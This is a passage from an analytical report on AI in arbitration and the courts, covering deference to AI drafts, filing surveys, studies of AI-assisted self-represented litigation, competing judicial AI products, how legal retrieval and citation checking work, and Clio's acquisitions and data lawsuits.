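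Courts might not enforce the awards. American courts can set an award aside on narrow grounds, such as corruption, serious procedural misconduct or an arbitrator who exceeded the powers the parties gave, but they do not normally correct mistakes of law. A losing party might argue that it was promised a human decision and got a machine's. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision has already set aside an award for overreliance on AI.

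Rossi replies that both parties opted in and a human arbitrator issued the award, so it should be treated like any other. The rules support this view, since the parties expressly accept a preliminary decision by the AI. But they accept it on the understanding that a human will review it. A losing party who suspects that the arbitrator approved the AI's draft without properly reviewing it will find that hard to prove, because the parties never see the draft and agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify.

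The most difficult objection is that the arbitrator may defer to the AI's draft. In an ordinary case, the arbitrator forms a view while reading what may be hundreds of pages, whereas in an AI-led case the arbitrator starts with a summary, then sees an analysis and a finished decision. Carver's arbitrator caught the problem with the change order by going back to the text message. A hurried arbitrator might have accepted the draft, which would have looked reasonable.

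The association has designed some protection against this. The arbitrator edits the issues before the software analyses them, and sees the parties' complaints about the software's summaries. Didia says the association also monitors how arbitrators edit the output. It could publish how often they change the winner or the amount, but a low rate could mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody is checking them properly. A better test would be to give some arbitrators the draft and others only the original documents, then compare their decisions. Closer checking would reduce the promised saving, since much of it comes from reading less.

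### From private parties to public courts

Parts of this process would work well in a public court. A judge could send both sides an AI summary before a hearing and ask what it had missed. A tenant might notice that it left out her request for repairs, an omission the judge could overlook. Courts also have plenty of closed cases on which to test a product before buying it, as the association did with its own.

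Other parts depend on arbitration's narrow setting. The AI Arbitrator works from what two parties submit, including the law they cite. A judge often has to find law that neither side mentioned, especially when nobody in the case has a lawyer, so court software also needs reliable legal research. Judges must also decide which witnesses to believe. The law firm Quinn Emanuel doubts that anyone can easily program that kind of judgment, and the association has so far avoided the problem by having the AI Arbitrator consider only documents.

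Consent does not carry over from arbitration to court. Carver could turn down the AI and have a human-led arbitration, but a tenant facing eviction cannot choose her judge and will normally have no say in what software the judge uses. Because a court cannot tell her that she agreed to the process, it needs its own answers on bias and deference. Unlike Carver, she has a right of appeal on points of law, but the appeal court would see the judge's opinion without necessarily knowing that software wrote the first draft.

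McCormack told Feiner that criminal cases, and cases citizens bring against the government, should always be resolved "in courthouses and in public". Such cases make up much of the work of the judges she now hopes to sell to. Software that finds a document in a criminal file fits easily with her position. If the judge starts from a draft opinion written by AI, the process is much closer to the one she built for contractors, but the defendant has not opted in to it.

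## Court workloads and the first AI tools for judges, 2023 to 2026

Clio says courts need help because their caseloads are growing and their resources are limited. Much of the evidence comes from a yearly survey of state courts by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts. The institute is the research and publishing arm of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI to judges and so benefits when courts decide they need it.

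The Thomson Reuters Institute surveyed 443 judges and court staff online in March and April for the 2025 edition of *Staffing, Operations and Technology*. Sixty-eight percent said their court had been short of staff in the past year, and 48 percent said they did not have enough time for their work. Only 17 percent said their court used generative AI. LawSites reported that 70 percent said their courts did not allow employees to use AI tools for court business, and three quarters said their court had provided no AI training.

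The next edition, the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology*, came out in August 2026. It had only 116 respondents, along with two focus groups.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 443 | 116 |
| Court short of staff in the past year | 68% | 59% |
| Caseload up over two years | 45% | about 50% |
| Backlog up over two years | 20% | about 25% |
| Court provides AI training | 25% | 39% |
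| Court uses AI | 17% (generative AI) | just over 10% (AI tools integrated into operations) |

Most of these changes are too small to mean much with so few respondents in 2026. Even if both surveys had used random samples, the nine-point fall in staff shortages could be due to chance. The increase in training is more convincing. The apparent fall in AI use probably reflects a difference in question wording, since a court can use generative AI without integrating it into its operations. In 2026 an overwhelming majority of respondents said they used AI in their own work, mostly public tools such as ChatGPT.

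State caseloads have grown since the pandemic, as Clio says, but they are still below their earlier level. The 2026 report cites data from the National Center for State Courts showing that they fell by 27 percent between 2012 and 2024. More than half of the respondents said the issues they handled had become more complex, which could make the work harder even with fewer cases.

The worst shortages are among court staff rather than judges. Of the respondents whose courts had been short of staff, 72 percent expected to lack clerks and clerk staff (who run the court's office, unlike judges' law clerks) in the coming year. Respondents in both years called data entry the most error-prone task. In 2025, 55 percent of judges and law clerks had enough time for their work, compared with 43 percent of administrative staff. A product that reads briefs for judges would do little to help staff with data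 entry.

Some judges need that help. One told the 2026 researchers that funding problems had left the judge without a clerk, and that AI tools now transcribed hearings and compared them with the law. Arredondo was referring to judges like this one when he talked about state courts with few or no law clerks.

### Whether AI brings more people to court

Nan Zhong, an engineering manager at Google, contacted some 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suing universities that had rejected his son. He couldn't find a lawyer to take the cases, so in early 2025 he and his son drafted the complaints with AI, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. If many people are doing the same, AI is adding to the workload that Clio wants to help courts manage.

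The best data come from the federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. Self-represented litigants appeared in about 11 percent of cases from 2005 to 2022 and in 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives a count of 29,323 for 2026 as of May. If that count began with the fiscal year in October, the full-year total was on course to reach about 44,000 or more.

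Shah and Levy also grouped case types by how common self-representation was before ChatGPT. The increase was concentrated in types where it was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and was almost absent in types such as patents, where writing the first document is a small part of the work. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year before ChatGPT, so a local change in one or two courts cannot explain the rise.

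They then ran 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, through a commercial AI detector. It flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) instead scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs for uniform sentence length, varied vocabulary and words common in AI writing. After subtracting the share that would have scored highly before ChatGPT, he estimated that 13.9 percent of complaints written without a court form showed signs of AI.

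Neither study shows that AI caused the increase, and Shah and Levy explicitly do not claim that it did. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no group of litigants without access to use for comparison.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, tried to measure AI's effect on self-representation by comparing ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in 89 federal districts. Prisoners generally have little access to chatbots, so AI should affect ordinary cases much more. The comparison removes the effect of changes common to both groups in a district, such as a new filing fee. Relative to prisoners' petitions, the self-represented share of ordinary cases was 0.3 percentage points higher in fiscal 2023 than in 2022, 1.5 points higher in 2024 and 6.6 points higher in 2025. Allowing for an earlier upward trend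 reduced the 2025 figure to 5.7 points.

Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group. About nine in ten already represent themselves, so that share has little room to rise, and a slight fall in it accounts for part of the 6.6 points. Prisoners also do not face the same economic pressures as people outside prison. All three researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, though their court figures come from public records.

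Economic pressure, one of the main rival explanations, seems to fit the data poorly. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to rising household debt and argues that people who fall behind on payments get sued and can't afford a lawyer. That should produce more self-represented defendants, but Shah and Levy found that almost all the growth came from plaintiffs. Cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,896. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42 to 36 percent.

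Hardship could still lead people to sue without a lawyer, and it probably has before. Law360 Pulse reports that federal filings by self-represented litigants rose by nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013, a period that included the Great Recession. Georgetown Law gives an increase of 42 percent for 2008 to 2012, which is still only about half the 86 percent that Zhang and colleagues found between fiscal 2022 and 2025.

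Georgetown Law's other explanation is better. In 2025 the federal government dropped many consumer protection cases and froze new civil rights litigation, which may have left people to bring their own cases. That would add plaintiffs in roughly the types of case that increased, and the biggest increase came in 2025. But it cannot explain why the self-represented share had already reached 14.5 percent in fiscal 2024, before the change of administration.

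Georgetown Law also doubts the AI detector, because the benchmark that Shah and Levy cited for its accuracy did not include legal text. But in their own sample, the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints filed before ChatGPT was in wide use, which suggests that false alarms are rare. The detector may well miss AI text that a person has rewritten, in which case AI use is higher than Shah and Levy estimate.

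AI probably caused a good part of the increase in federal filings, but nobody has established how much. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that no study had yet shown whether AI was driving litigation "that otherwise would not have come to court".

State courts matter more to Clio's business than federal courts, but the evidence that AI is increasing the number of cases is weaker there. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts because filing there is cheaper and easier. Zhang and colleagues found no increase in California small claims cases, where the complaint is a one-page form and lawyers may not appear. If AI mainly helps people write difficult documents, it may have little effect on the number of cases that start with a simple form. Nearly two thirds of respondents to the 2026 state survey reported seeing more AI-written filings from self-represented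 litigants, but some of those litigants would have filed anyway.

### What the extra filings do to a judge's day

Self-represented cases now generate more documents. Shah and Levy counted docket entries in the first 180 days of each case in 54 federal districts with full records. By the second quarter of 2025, the average self-represented case had 23.3 entries, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. The number of cases also rose, so each court's total was 158 percent above its earlier average. Cases took about as long to finish as before, so judges and their staff handled more documents in the same time.

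The documents may also take longer to check. In Cohen-Sasson's sample of complaints written without a form, those with signs of AI had a median of six legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Of the cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of those with signs of AI and 53.6 percent of the others. Many recent cases were still open, so those rates could change.

A judge may therefore have to look up more authorities before dismissing a weak complaint. Software that finds each cited case and compares it with the claim would help, whether or not AI caused the lawsuit. But a summary could hide the one good claim in a badly organised complaint, which matters a great deal to a plaintiff without a lawyer.

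### What federal judges use

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60 percent of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers, reporting that they used a particular tool but later saying that they did not use AI in their work.

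Legal research was the most common use, at 30 percent. Only 1.8 percent, or two judges, used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Federal judges are thus a market for research help, but they have so far shown very little sign of wanting software to write their decisions.

Judges who used AI preferred tools made for lawyers, which is encouraging for Clio, but they mostly used Thomson Reuters products. About 38 percent had tried the AI research features in Westlaw, the company's legal research database, and 21 percent had tried its assistant, CoCounsel. Only one judge had used Vincent AI, the assistant Clio acquired with vLex, and did so rarely. ChatGPT, which judges can use even if their court has no contract with its maker, had been used by 29 percent.

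Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* covers a National Center for State Courts study in which every participating judge used generative AI. The centre had chosen early adopters, so the result is not evidence of general demand. Even these judges found AI most useful for administrative work such as drafting speeches and planning legal education events, though some used it to summarise long filings.

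### Learned Hand, a specialist competitor

A company called Learned Hand already sells the sort of product Clio has promised. Its AI assistant is made only for courts and uses language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The judge or a lawyer on the court's staff gives the software the papers for a motion (a request for the court to decide something). The papers can run to hundreds of pages. The software then produces a summary of the arguments, a research memo or a draft tentative ruling, which is a provisional decision that California judges often give the parties before a hearing. It can also use samples of the judge's earlier writing to make its drafts sound like that judge.

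The software checks citations by comparing every sentence of a draft order with the sources it cites, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). The judge can open those sources and verify the text. The comparison should catch a sentence that misstates a case, if it is accurate. It is much less useful for finding arguments the draft left out, because there is no sentence to check.

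Los Angeles County's trial court began a pilot in February 2026. Six civil judges took part at first, according to Briefly's *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. The contract is worth roughly $314,000 and includes plans to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases, LAist reported. Riverside County, also in California, agreed to pay $10,000 for a test in which staff lawyers mainly use the tool to draft research memos.

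Learned Hand said it had tested the product for accuracy and bias but had not published the results when LAist reported on the pilots. Los Angeles officials would not describe in detail how they would evaluate the tool, according to CalMatters. Without stated criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a pilot has succeeded or the court has simply become used to the software.

Los Angeles County's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, worried that AI-written tentative rulings could subtly sway a judge. Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, compared the tool to a sous chef and said no technology company should make consequential decisions for the public. Both men want the judge to decide, but they disagree about whether a judge who starts with a finished draft is still deciding freely. The AI Arbitrator raises the same problem for arbitrators.

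The Michigan Supreme Court is also a Learned Hand customer. The company announced the contract in August 2025, more than two and a half years after McCormack left the court (Learned Hand, 2025). Before signing, the court ran a pilot in which users compared the tool's output with the court's own work from past cases. This was a sensible test because the court already knew what good work on those cases looked like.

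The court McCormack used to lead, where she presumably still has many contacts, has bought from one of Clio's competitors. By March 2026, Klapper said, court systems in ten states were using Learned Hand. Clio will have to persuade at least some customers to switch or to pay for two products.

### CoCounsel, from a company judges already know

Arredondo cofounded Casetext, where CoCounsel began, so he will compete with a product whose early versions he helped create. Thomson Reuters now sells CoCounsel Legal to courts as an addition to the research material that judges have used for decades.

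A clerk can upload briefs, motions, trial records or handwritten filings to Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. The company says on its sales page for courts, *AI built for the bench*, that CoCounsel can summarise them, build a timeline, compare the two sides' arguments and write a first draft of a memo or order. It uses Westlaw to check whether cited authorities are accurate and still good law. It also looks for authorities that a party has mischaracterised or left out, which is harder than checking that a case exists.

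Thomson Reuters advertises savings of nine hours a week for each clerk. But in a 2026 survey by the company's own institute, judges and law clerks expected AI to save them just over two hours a week this year and about eight hours a week within five years. The survey covered all kinds of AI, so some CoCounsel users may save more than the average respondent. But a court should ask whose time Thomson Reuters measured and whether it subtracted the time spent checking the output.

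The sales page lists no price or court customers. In the federal survey, 8 percent of the judges who replied used CoCounsel at least weekly.

### Tools that courts make for themselves

Courts have mostly used their own AI projects for administration. The National Center for State Courts' *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025) presents three as case studies: a chatbot for court staff called EVA, a portal for monitoring guardianships, and a system that processes electronic filings for approval. In Los Angeles, people can reschedule jury duty through a conversation with an AI system linked to the court's records, according to *Courts grapple with AI revolution amid staffing crisis* (Runyon, 2025).

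These projects address the shortage of clerks better than a drafting assistant does, and their output is easier to check. A juror will usually notice a wrong date, and a filing system can send doubtful documents to a person. None of the projects requires software to determine what the law is, so a court can build one without its own legal research database.

New Jersey may go further and build its own tool. Its courts have a pilot for exploring secure, internal AI and a process for evaluating possible projects, and they could spread the cost across about 460 trial judges. A smaller court would find it harder to hire developers and keep a tool up to date, so it would be more likely to buy from Clio or a competitor, though it would also have less money to spend.

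### How a court buys an AI tool

A purchase often starts with a small trial. Public bodies generally have to publish their requirements and compare competing bids for large contracts, but they can use simpler procedures for small ones. Riverside's $10,000 test was probably small enough to avoid the longer process. A small trial lets the seller start quickly, but if the court wants the tool for every judge, it may have to open the larger contract to competitors.

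Someone also has to approve the project, and the National Center for State Courts recommends a governance committee that includes judges or administrators with authority to decide, technical experts, and staff who know the daily work. In Orange County, California, a data council and the court's leaders oversee AI strategy. The committee should decide what problem the court wants to solve before considering vendors' products. If the problem is late data entry, for instance, the court has no reason to buy a tool for drafting opinions.

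Court technology budgets are tight. In the 2025 state survey, 30 percent of respondents expected theirs to fall and 22 percent expected it to rise. A court must pay for training and technical support as well as the software, and a grant that covers a pilot may not cover the annual fee afterwards.

Whether a contract covers one court or a whole state makes a big difference to the seller. Los Angeles and Riverside signed separate agreements although both are in California, and the Michigan Supreme Court's contract covered its own staff, not every trial court in Michigan. A statewide agreement could reach hundreds of judges, but it needs more approvals and a product that works for very different courts. Los Angeles has one of the largest court systems in the country, yet its contract equals less than 0.1% of Clio's annual recurring revenue. Clio would need many such contracts, or some much larger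 ones, before courts became an important part of its business.

Two thirds of respondents to the 2026 survey named data security as a barrier to using AI. Court files can contain a child's medical history or the name of an informant, so a court has to know where the seller stores documents, who can read them and whether anybody uses them to train a model. Arizona's courts approve some AI tools for all purposes and others only for public material, which would be of little use to a judge with a sealed file.

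Outside certification addresses some of these questions. Thomson Reuters says CoCounsel meets SOC 2, a standard under which auditors examine a company's security controls, and is "on track" for FedRAMP, the federal government's programme for approving cloud services. These reviews cover data protection, so the court still has to test separately whether the software describes a case correctly.

An AI tool must also work with the court's case management system. If the two aren't connected, a clerk has to download each document, upload it to the tool and copy the result back, which uses up some of the time saved and risks putting a document in the wrong case. A connected tool can open the file directly, but it must follow the same rules on sealed documents and detect when a correction is filed. A seller may need to build only one connection in a state with a single system, but might need to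 build many in a state like Michigan, where trial courts used up to twenty systems.

More than 80 percent of respondents to the 2025 survey said their courts had case management, document management and electronic filing systems, which gives their suppliers an advantage. Warren (2025) notes in *Courts remain slow to AI adoption* that these suppliers are rapidly adding features that summarise documents, answer questions about them and create timelines. A court could therefore get an adequate summary from software it already has, and Clio would have to show that its own software was enough of an improvement to justify another contract.

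## Clio's route from law firms to courts, 2008 to November 2026

Clio's founders, Jack Newton and Rian Gauvreau, met in Edmonton, Canada, when they were eight. Gauvreau managed information technology at Gowlings, one of Canada's largest law firms, and Newton worked at a life sciences startup. Newton says in *Clio and the cloud, 10 years later* that in 2008 he saw an opening in cloud computing, which lets customers use software over the internet instead of installing it on their own machines.

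Clio debuted in 2008 at ABA Techshow, a legal technology conference, and for a long time sold its software mainly to small law firms, according to ABA Journal's *What's next for Clio?* (2024). Small firms were the obvious buyers because few of them employed anyone to maintain a server. The software helped them run their offices, but their lawyers needed another company's database for legal research.

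Clio raised $250 million in 2019, which LawSites' *More from ClioCloud9* (2019) describes as one of the largest funding rounds ever for a legal technology company. By July 2024 investors valued Clio at $3 billion, but it still did not own a major collection of court decisions.

### Buying a law library

Newton first met Lluís Faus, the chief executive of the Barcelona company vLex, in May 2025. Clio completed its $1 billion purchase of vLex 180 days later, on 10 November, according to LawSites' *Clio Completes Historic $1 Billion vLex Acquisition* (2025). At the same time, Clio raised $500 million from investors at a $5 billion valuation, according to Legal IT Insider's *Clio completes $1bn acquisition of vLex* (2025). It also arranged a $350 million debt facility.

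The American part of the collection came from Fastcase, a legal research company founded in 1999 that merged with its competitor Casemaker at the end of 2020 and with vLex in 2023. Fastcase had also bought Docket Alarm, a docket data company founded by Michael Sander. Clio therefore got court decisions from Fastcase and Casemaker, filings from Docket Alarm and foreign law from vLex in one purchase.

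Clio has the third-largest collection in legal research, behind Westlaw and LexisNexis, according to *Shubham Datta, VP of Corporate Development at Clio, on Clio's $1B acquisition*, an interview by the investment research firm Sacra. Sacra writes in its summary that the collection has more than a billion cases from over 200 jurisdictions. That number almost certainly includes other kinds of document, because a billion cases would average five million per jurisdiction, and the Canadian database that Clio later bought has about 470,000.

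The purchase also makes Clio's growth harder to interpret. Sacra's *Clio vs. Filevine* (2026) estimates that Clio's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, rose from $235 million in 2024 to about $433 million at the end of 2025. In May 2026 Clio said it had reached $500 million and credited vLex and a new work platform for much of the growth, according to The Global Legal Post's *Canadian AI legal management platform Clio hires Casetext co-founder*. Some of the 84 percent rise in 2025 therefore came from adding vLex's customers. They probably also account for some of the increase in Clio's users, from more than 200,000 legal professionals before the deal to 400,000 after it.

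Clio quickly started to combine the two businesses. In October 2025, a few weeks before its purchase of vLex closed, Clio announced Clio Work, its AI workspace for research and drafting, at its annual conference, ClioCon (Clio, 2025). Clio Docket, which developed from Docket Alarm, is now part of Clio Work. A later addition, Docket Insights, shows litigators current activity in American courts alongside statutes and decisions. Vincent, the assistant that came with vLex, can also draw on a large firm's own records of a case.

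A litigator may pay for docket data to find out what has happened in other people's cases. A judge already has the file for the case in front of her, so Clio's docket collection would help her mainly by showing how other courts handled similar disputes. The collection may be more useful to Clio's developers, who can use millions of real motions and orders to build and test a product before any court gives them access to its own files.

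In June 2026 Clio bought Jurisage, a Canadian legal AI and data company (Clio, 2026). A month later it launched Clio Work in Canada using Jurisage's database, which the company updates daily (Mach, 2026, *Clio unveils legal AI workspace after Jurisage acquisition*). Clio had already spent $1 billion on a global library, but it still bought more data to serve its home country. A judge in one country or state can make little use of decisions from another, so the Jurisage purchase changes almost nothing for American courts, and Clio may have to buy more data for other places too.

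### How a research tool finds and checks a case

Suppose the invented dispute between Northfield Drywall and Carver Builders had gone to a state trial court. The judge wants to know whether Northfield can collect for the extra walls when the contract required a signed change order and Carver's site manager only sent a text message. Most research tools would handle her question roughly as follows.

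The seller prepares the database in advance by dividing each decision into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and labeling them with the court, date and case name. A program called an embedding model then converts each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

When the judge types her question, the software converts it in the same way and looks for the passages whose lists are most similar. A common measure, cosine similarity, treats each list as an arrow and calculates the angle between two arrows. A smaller angle should mean a closer meaning. The software can therefore find a decision in which an owner "waived the writing requirement by conduct", even though the judge used none of those words. It usually runs a keyword search too, because a statute number has to match exactly. It then ranks all the results and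 keeps the best few dozen passages.

This search can fail without any sign. The most important case may be missing from the database, or the software may rank it just below the cut-off. A retrieved passage may come from a dissent, or from a court's summary of an argument it goes on to reject. The fact that makes a case different, such as a site manager's written authority to order extra work, may be in another passage the software did not retrieve.

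The software then gives a language model the question and the passages, with instructions to answer only from those passages and to cite them. The model might write that a builder can give up the requirement for a signed order by asking for work and accepting it. That could accurately summarize one decision but be too broad for another, in which the company's owner made the request in person. The model may also combine rules from two states or fill a gap with material from its training.

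Next, the software checks the citations. It can easily look up whether a case exists and whether a quotation matches the text, so a good tool should catch nearly all invented cases. It is harder to decide whether the case supports the sentence that cites it. A second language model often does this, and it can misread the case in the same way as the first.

The last step is to check that each case is still good law, meaning that no later court has reversed or overruled it. Lawyers do this with a citator, an index of later decisions that cite a case and how they treated it. The best known are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Thomson Reuters. According to *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026), Clio's competitor Filevine launched a citator built with AI in September 2026, and its chief executive says it performs at least as well as those two.

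A citator can miss a problem if a higher court changes the rule without naming the older case, or if the legislature changes the statute behind it. It can also give a false alarm when a court overrules a case on one point but leaves the part Northfield needs untouched. Its results also don't reflect new decisions that aren't in the database yet.

Small error rates add up over a long document. If 98 percent of a tool's citations support the sentences they are attached to (an illustrative figure, not a measurement of any product) and the errors are independent, a memo with ten citations has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one bad one. Even a memo with ten good citations can be wrong, because the tool may have failed to find the case that favours Carver. The judge cannot discover that by clicking on the links, so she has to search again or rely on Carver's lawyer, if there is one,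 to raise it.

Another danger is that a model can mistake a brief for a ruling. Dockets are full of briefs in which lawyers present their preferred version of the law as settled. Any product that searches Clio's dockets and decisions together would need to track who wrote each passage and whether the court agreed.

### Arredondo's plan

Pablo Arredondo was a patent litigator at Kirkland & Ellis and Quinn Emanuel before he cofounded Casetext in 2013. At Casetext he helped develop CARA, which analysed a lawyer's uploaded brief and suggested relevant cases, and he later helped develop CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext for $650 million in cash, and Arredondo became a vice president responsible for CoCounsel. He left at the end of 2025.

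Arredondo had noticed years earlier that judges might be customers. He told LawSites that courts began using Parallel Search, a Casetext tool for litigators, although the company had never marketed it to them. This is a better reason to expect demand than a general complaint about caseloads, because the courts found the product themselves. But Arredondo did not say how many courts used it, and their use of a search tool doesn't show that they want AI throughout a judge's work.

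Between jobs, Arredondo spent several months on a project at Cornell's Legal Information Institute, which publishes law free online. He used language models to annotate the American code of conduct for judges with writing on judicial ethics from rabbinic, Islamic and Roman Catholic traditions. He said the project deepened his appreciation of the judge's role and of how old its tensions are.

In August 2026 Clio assigned Arredondo to establish a product line for courts, separate from its products for lawyers, and to help shape AI across its main platform. He reports to John Foreman, the chief product officer, and said he would have to assemble a team. Clio presented the court business as a natural extension of what it had built for law firms, while Arredondo said in the same announcement that courts require "a fundamentally different standard".

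Both statements can be true. Lawyers and judges could use the same database and much of the same search software, but a litigator wants the best argument for one client, while a judge needs the best argument on each side. A tool that has learned from lawyers' behaviour to favour authorities that help a client's case over those that hurt it would be bad for a judge.

Arredondo made a similar distinction when he introduced the phrase "judiciary grade", in contrast to "fiduciary grade", which people in the industry use for tools that meet a lawyer's duties to clients. He said judges and lawyers both care about accuracy and security, so the difference begins with removing features that judges do not need. That would make the software simpler, but a court would still not know whether it is impartial. Clio could help courts assess this by publishing, for instance, how often its summaries omit an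 argument from each side's brief.

The three kinds of judge Arredondo mentioned would probably need quite different software. An appellate judge works from a fixed record and long briefs, so she might want to check every claim against the transcript page it cites. A trial judge with twenty motions in a morning needs to know quickly what each party wants and whether the papers are complete, and many of those papers may come from people without lawyers. A magistrate judge deciding whether a company can withhold 4,000 emails has to sort documents more than research law.

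Good results for one of them would be weak evidence of how a tool would perform for the others. A tool that is accurate on professionally written appeal briefs might do badly on a handwritten complaint. Clio may therefore have to build and test several products for a market that is small by its standards, since the United States has roughly 30,000 judges and Clio already has more than 400,000 users.

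Ambrogi asked Arredondo whether Clio meant to build practice management software for judges or to look at every way AI could improve the administration of justice. Arredondo chose the second, including how courts deal with self-represented litigants. This is much broader than helping a judge read a file, and could include screening filings or explaining procedures to the public. Clio's software would then be directly involved in people's cases before a judge had seen them.

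Arredondo denied that the aim is to replace judges, saying, "Short answer is absolutely not." He then added, "I don't see this fully replacing judges." The word "fully" makes the second answer weaker than the first, though it would be unfair to read much into one word in a conversation. Clio has not yet said which tasks it would refuse to automate, and a court will need to know that more than it needs a general denial.

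### Three billion tokens in a day

Arredondo's estimate of three billion tokens reaching court dockets on one Monday equals about 7.5 million pages, assuming 0.75 words per token and 300 words per page.

If the country's judges shared the pages equally, each would get about 250, or 75,000 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take five hours a day, on top of hearings and writing. No judge works this way, because many filings are routine notices or undisputed exhibits, and clerks handle some of them. Arredondo was also talking about a Monday, which may be busier than other days.

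Self-represented litigants in the federal courts can account for very little of the total. Shah and Levy report 41,490 such cases in fiscal 2025, with about 23 docket entries each in their first 180 days, or roughly 3,900 entries per working day. Even at ten pages an entry, that is 39,000 pages, about half of one percent of 7.5 million. If Arredondo's estimate is about right, most of the text must come from lawyers, criminal cases and the state courts.

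At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, a language model could process the whole day's filings for $6,000, so the cost of machine reading is no longer an obstacle. Making sure the software identified what mattered is more expensive, and that cost depends much more on the number of decisions than on the number of pages.

Arredondo seemed to want something broader than individual summaries. He compared the task to CARA, which analysed one brief at a time, and proposed looking "across the whole genome of everything that's being uploaded". Such a system could detect the same false citation in six courts, or a debt collector filing identical complaints with the same mistake. A judge who reads one case at a time could not see either pattern. But the system would also show her information that neither party had put in evidence, which she might not be allowed to consider.

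### Whether Clio is the first

City AM, a London business newspaper, called the plan an industry first because a legal AI firm of Clio's "size and scale" was building a dedicated product for the judiciary (Harris-Davison, 2026, *Clio hires legal tech veteran to overhaul backlogged courts*). The newspaper gave no source for the claim, and Clio did not make it in its own announcement.

The claim is hard to defend. Learned Hand, a much smaller company than Clio, already had a product made only for courts. Thomson Reuters advertises "court-specific AI tools" and sells CoCounsel to courts. Sacra puts the revenue of its Westlaw business alone at $2.9 billion, almost six times Clio's annual recurring revenue.

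In August 2026 Clio had only a plan for a separate product line for judges, who were already using its competitors' products. City AM could still argue that Clio was the first large legal AI firm to plan one, because Thomson Reuters is a publisher and CoCounsel began as a product for lawyers.

Clio did not say which countries it would start with. City AM connected the plan to England's Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases and had a backlog of about 80,000. Clio has offices in London and Manchester, but McCormack's contacts and most of the docket data are American, so Clio is much more likely to start in the United States.

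### Lawsuits over access to case law

Nobody can own the text of an American court decision. Companies such as Clio charge for collecting decisions from many courts, putting them in a consistent form and delivering new ones quickly. Clio's advantage over smaller competitors depends partly on how freely those competitors can use the collections Clio bought, a question that has led to two lawsuits.

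Fastcase sued Alexi, a legal AI company, on 26 November 2025, about two weeks after Fastcase became part of Clio. Fastcase had licensed its data to Alexi in 2021. Fastcase says the licence allowed only internal research, in which Alexi's staff lawyers could use the cases to prepare memos for clients, according to Law360's *Legal Publisher Says AI Firm Made Improper Use Of Database*. Fastcase alleges that from 2023 Alexi built a competing research platform and showed the cases directly to its users, according to LawSites' *Fastcase Files Lawsuit Against Alexi Over Alleged Data Misuse and Trademark Infringement* (2025).

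Alexi (2026) admitted in its answer to the court to signing the licence and using AI to prepare memos, but denied Fastcase's description of the terms. It also filed counterclaims and says Clio engineered the lawsuit to stifle competition. Outsiders cannot tell whose reading of the licence is better, because it is under seal and neither company would show it to BetaKit (*Clio takes Alexi to court over database*). The law firm Proskauer expects that any judgment could show how courts apply broad restrictions such as "internal research" to generative AI (*Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*).

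The second dispute is about a much older contract. In 2017 the research startup ROSS Intelligence licensed Casemaker's collection of decisions for $900,000, plus $50,000 a year for updates with new cases. ROSS stopped operating in January 2021, after Thomson Reuters sued it for copyright infringement. In June 2026 its cofounder Andrew Arruda emailed Newton to say that ROSS was restarting and wanted the updates again.

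Clio refused and, on 22 October, asked a federal court in Virginia to rule that it does not have to supply them. *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes both positions. ROSS relies on emails from February 2021 in which a Fastcase executive suggested pausing the invoices and Arruda agreed. It says the contract paused too, kept renewing every three years and now runs until 2029. Clio replies that the emails concerned only invoices, that any change to the contract needed a signed document, and that ROSS had stopped paying in 2020 and then said nothing for more than five years.

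ROSS can keep the decisions it received before it closed, whichever side wins. But a research tool whose newest case is from January 2021 is nearly useless for checking whether a decision is still good law, so the valuable part of the contract is now the steady supply of new cases. ROSS would get them for only $50,000 a year from a company that paid $1 billion for vLex.

Neither dispute is likely to stop Clio from using the data, so the direct risk to its court product is small. The disputes would affect competition more. If Alexi and ROSS win, smaller companies could offer courts research tools without first building a database, and Clio would have to compete more on quality. If Clio wins, courts may have fewer sellers. Judges may also find it odd to pay Clio for a collection of their own decisions while it is suing to limit who else can have that collection.

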